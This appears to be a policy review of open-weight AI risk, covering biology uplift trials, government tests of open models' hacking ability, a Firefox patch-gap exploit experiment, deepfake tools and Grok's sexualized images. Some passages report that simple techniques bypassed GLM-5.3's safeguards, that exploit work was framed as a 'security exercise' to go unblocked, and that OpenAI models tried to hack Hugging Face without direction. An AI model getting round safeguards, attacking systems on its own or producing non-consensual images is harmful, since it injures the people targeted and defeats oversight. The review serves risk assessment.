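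Amodei thinks open models may carry a higher risk because their developers lose control of them, but he wrote that the size of any increase "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Kapoor and colleagues want something similar, but Amodei would make the tests compulsory and hold them before release. He did not name any capability that developers must never publish, or say what should happen to a model that fails.

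His main worry about openness is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defense takes years. If he is right, giving both sides the same model would help the attacker more. The paper's low risk rating for software flaws rests on the assumption that defenders keep the advantage, which would then not hold in biology.

Kapoor and colleagues can accept an absolute limit on risk without giving up their test, because total risk bears on whether anyone should have the model, while marginal risk bears on whether a rule should treat open and closed versions differently. A regulator who finds both versions too dangerous has grounds to restrict both, but would miss the problem by looking only at the difference between them.

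### The burden of proof for an irreversible act

The paper advises governments to do research first and intervene later if the results justify it. This suits products that officials can withdraw if problems emerge in use, but Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later and cannot close an open one. Delaying a release by mistake withholds the model's benefits for as long as the delay lasts, while a mistaken release can go on causing harm indefinitely.

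*Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 policy paper on open-weight models, recommends "safety cases". A safety case sets out precise safety claims about a model, with the evidence and argument for each, to show that the model meets a defined standard. This would reverse the burden of proof, because the developer would have to establish that a release is safe enough, and a lack of evidence would count against publishing.

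Precaution also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that a model at the frontier may have unfamiliar risks, but opposes holding open models back for that reason. Nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless, so a standard that required such proof would amount to a ban.

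The demand for evidence is also less one-sided than it seems. The six-step test does not require a controlled experiment, since Thiel and colleagues received full marks without one. Developers can gather some evidence in advance, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for dangerous tasks before publishing them. For the few most capable models, it seems reasonable to require that work before release, because the developer has the model, money and expertise to do it, which outsiders lack until the weights are public.

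A rule limited to the most capable models would still not cover the generators used to make sexual images of real people, as Bommasani and colleagues had warned about licensing. Amodei's list of tests omits such images, and according to the 2026 safety report, company frameworks emphasize them less.

### Developers as their own judges

A company can greatly influence the result of a marginal-risk test by choosing the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with the world before modern AI, for example with 2023 technology, from comparisons with the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of AI developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. When a policy doesn't specify one, a reader cannot tell whether "little added risk" means that a model is barely more useful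 to an attacker than a library, or barely worse than another dangerous model.

Developers have a legitimate reason to prefer measuring marginal risk, which GovAI describes as generally easier than estimating total risk. An experimenter can compare people who have a model with people who don't, without estimating how many attacks will occur. But the 2026 safety report found few external assessments of whether companies follow their policies, little public information and no standardized audits.

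Critics of open weights also have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who said such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Because both sides have commercial interests, there is reason for a third party to measure the risk and for developers to publish results against both a fixed baseline and a current one.

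Casper's co-authors come from both sides of the argument. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson had also co-written the 2024 paper. Others included Bengio and Elizabeth Seger, whose study of open releases the 2024 paper had scored as incomplete. The group examined what developers reported about ten heavily downloaded families of language models, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how a model behaves after someone tampers with it to cause harm, and no developer reported a staged release. The developers may have done work they did not publish, but an outsider could not have completed the six-step test from what they published. Casper and colleagues, citing Kapoor and colleagues, call it "unclear" how much risk open weights add compared with closed ones.

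## Evidence since 2024 on biology, cyberattacks and intimate imagery

Researchers have now made some of the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues found missing. In biology, experiments up to 2025 suggest that open weights added little danger, though newer models could change that. In cybersecurity, open models have improved so much that the paper's low rating for marginal risk is out of date, though there is little public evidence of serious attacks so far. The paper's "considerable" rating for sexual images of real people still holds, but in January 2026 a closed service also produced sexualized images at very large scale.

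### Biology: from finding information to doing the work

In early 2024, Mouton and colleagues and Patwardhan and colleagues each ran an experiment comparing language models with the internet, but the two experiments covered only finding information and planning. Someone with a good plan for growing a virus may still fail to carry it out in the lab.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. About 5.2 percent of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (roughly five), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent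 of the internet group, but this difference fell just short of significance.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It does not rule out a modest benefit, which could still matter if many people tried.

The trial compared AI with the internet, so it provides only indirect evidence about open weights. If a model gives novices little measurable help, publishing its weights can't add much to what they can do in a laboratory. But this conclusion applies only to the generation of models tested. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, so people can now download models much more capable than those in the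 trial.

### Four verdicts on gpt-oss

OpenAI compared its open-weight model, gpt-oss, with several baselines before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

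The biology tests covered skills such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and knowing practical tricks that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI ran four tests itself, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more. No novices took part, so the results show what the model could do but not how much it would help a person.

| Baseline | Biology results for the worst-case version of gpt-oss |
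|---|---|
| OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability | Below it, judging by o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High |
| o3, in a version that does not refuse | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the other three; about equal on SecureBio's |
| Three leading open-weight models, on OpenAI's tests | Generally the most capable, with a clear lead on one test |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing, on SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better |

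Gpt-oss added a little compared with the open models that people could already download, but almost nothing compared with o3. Wallace and colleagues called this a "minimal marginal risk", and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, summarizes the same study as concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities. Both descriptions are accurate, but Zhang's makes the release sound riskier.

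OpenAI's comparison with its closed model o3 made releasing gpt-oss look less risky than it was for ordinary users of o3. OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as a stand-in for the most an attacker could get by tricking the real product. Ordinary customers had no such version, so gpt-oss would have added more capability to what they could already use. The comparison with rival open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because those models got no extra training in biology and might have matched gpt-oss if they had. When OpenAI tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss against these rivals, without web browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

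The baseline also changed during the study. Two of the three rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its comparison omits them. OpenAI had also begun to treat a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. An open model that only matched ChatGPT Agent would add no capability beyond what closed models already offered, but it would still reach OpenAI's own threshold for High.

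OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related material in gpt-oss's early training, which is one possible defense, but the results were discouraging. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way.

### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap between open and closed models in months by finding the earlier closed model that a new open one matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

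AISI used two kinds of tests. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, graded from novice to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer tests of that kind.

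Other groups have reached similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Lyptus Research found an average lag of 5.7 months on 291 tasks, the news site The Decoder reported. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes its estimate for GLM-5.3, the August successor to GLM-5.2.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus also estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a lag of 5.7 months would mean that the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

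The difference was larger still when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. They used the simulated network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious attacks let it run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average ExploitBench score of the leading US models.

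| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best closed models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack successfully.

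*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model did much better on general tests than on hacking because of its training data. A US official had accused Moonshot of training it on the output of an Anthropic model, and such output would contain little about hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This explanation is a guess about one model, but if it is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

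GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap soon afterward. According to Z.AI figures reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent in the government tests published three weeks earlier.

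Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so the improvement didn't require a new, larger base model. This is a problem for anyone testing an open model before release, because others may later train the published weights to do much more. OpenAI tried to anticipate this with its worst-case method for gpt-oss, but the method depends on the testers being at least as good at training models as the people who later train the released weights.

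### What an attacker can get from each

The US models in the Kimi K3 test ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare maximum ability, but a criminal who signs up for a closed service gets the version with safeguards. The closed models' advantage in criminal use may therefore be much smaller than their advantage in the table, and the open model may even be more useful to criminals.

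Anthropic examined this difference in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Without safeguards in the way, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article for a web-hosting company. Anthropic concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers.

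A determined attacker would try more than simple techniques, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, was testing its own product against a competitor's. But the government institutes have no competing product, and they also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same flawed code and got the same help from both. That example no longer represents an attacker's choice between closed and open models, at least for the hardest tasks.

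GLM-5.3 therefore adds a good deal of risk compared with a well-guarded closed service or with GLM-5.2. It adds no new ability compared with a closed model that has lost its safeguards. That comparison would matter most if attackers could easily remove those safeguards, and Anthropic's results are some evidence that they can't do so easily.

An experiment at Epoch AI came closer to a real attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it, when the fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to compromise all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Visiting a malicious page was enough to expose files on the visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing and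 took at most 48 hours, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

Ament and colleagues did not compare GLM-5.3 with a closed model or a human hacker, so their experiment doesn't measure marginal risk directly. They say, however, that such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the strongest closed models. They described the work to the model as a security exercise. Kapoor and colleagues had noted that hosting companies could monitor open models if they cooperated, but none of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for this experiment, including Z.AI, blocked the work.

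None of these tests measures actual harm. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims may be unable to tell which model was used to write an attack.

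### Do defenders still have the advantage?

The low rating in 2024 was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and some have. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations first, through a program called Project Glasswing, and that they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. GLM-5.3, an open model, arrived about four months after the program began. Organizations outside such programs got less of a head start, and once the weights were public, they had the same model as the attackers.

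Defenders need faster updates as well as better models, because finding flaws first helps only if the fixes reach users in time. The Firefox experiment shows that attackers can use a published fix as a guide, so a program that produces thousands of fixes could also give attackers thousands of brief opportunities. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours.

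Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, closed OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face without a person directing them. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face fought off the attack with the help of open-weight models. The usual worry is that open models will help attackers. Epoch's Firefox attacks relied on a flaw that nobody had made public, and Mozilla fixed it after the researchers reported it.

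Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. In Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 similarly matched the best closed model at finding flaws but trailed it at exploiting them. This pattern favors defenders, who need to find and fix flaws but don't usually need to exploit them. That advantage could disappear as open models get better at exploiting flaws.

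AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model made less progress for the money. These prices are low enough for a small company to check its own systems, but also for a criminal to attack many companies.

Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defense. That is still unsettled, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. Because an open model can now break into a current browser for $1,000, a rating of "low" needs more support than that assumption.

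### Sexual images of real people

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as considerable without counting the tools or images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the tools by searching Hugging Face and CivitAI for versions of image generators customized to depict a particular person. They found almost 35,000, mostly on CivitAI, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 96 percent targeted women, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

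Download counts don't measure how many sexual images people made, because one person may never use a downloaded version while another makes thousands of pictures with it, and not all pictures are sexual. But many of the versions signaled that their purpose was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and all of them were built on open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, so nobody could have published them without access to the weights. The figures support the mechanism that the 2024 paper described and show that people were using it widely.

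The paper's other comparison, with closed image generators, looks weaker since the case of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that used a closed image generator. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualized" is a wider category than NCII because it includes people in swimwear, and the group did not establish who had consented.

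Kapoor and colleagues had written that companies running closed generators can block such requests. The Grok case shows that a company may choose not to. An open image model adds much less risk when compared with a service like Grok in early January than when compared with a service that blocks them. Grok was also easier to use than a downloaded model and had a huge audience, so a closed product made the images easier to produce and spread.

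However, xAI's response shows an advantage of closed models. xAI restricted the feature within weeks, though only after a public outcry and pressure from governments. It could do so because it controlled the weights, whereas no one can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers.

### Political persuasion

On disinformation, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models, both open and closed, discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and a small open Llama model trained this way became about as persuasive as OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. Anyone with a small model's weights can attempt this kind of fine-tuning to make up for its size. But the participants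 had agreed to the conversations, whereas a real campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. The experiment did not test whether open weights make that easier.
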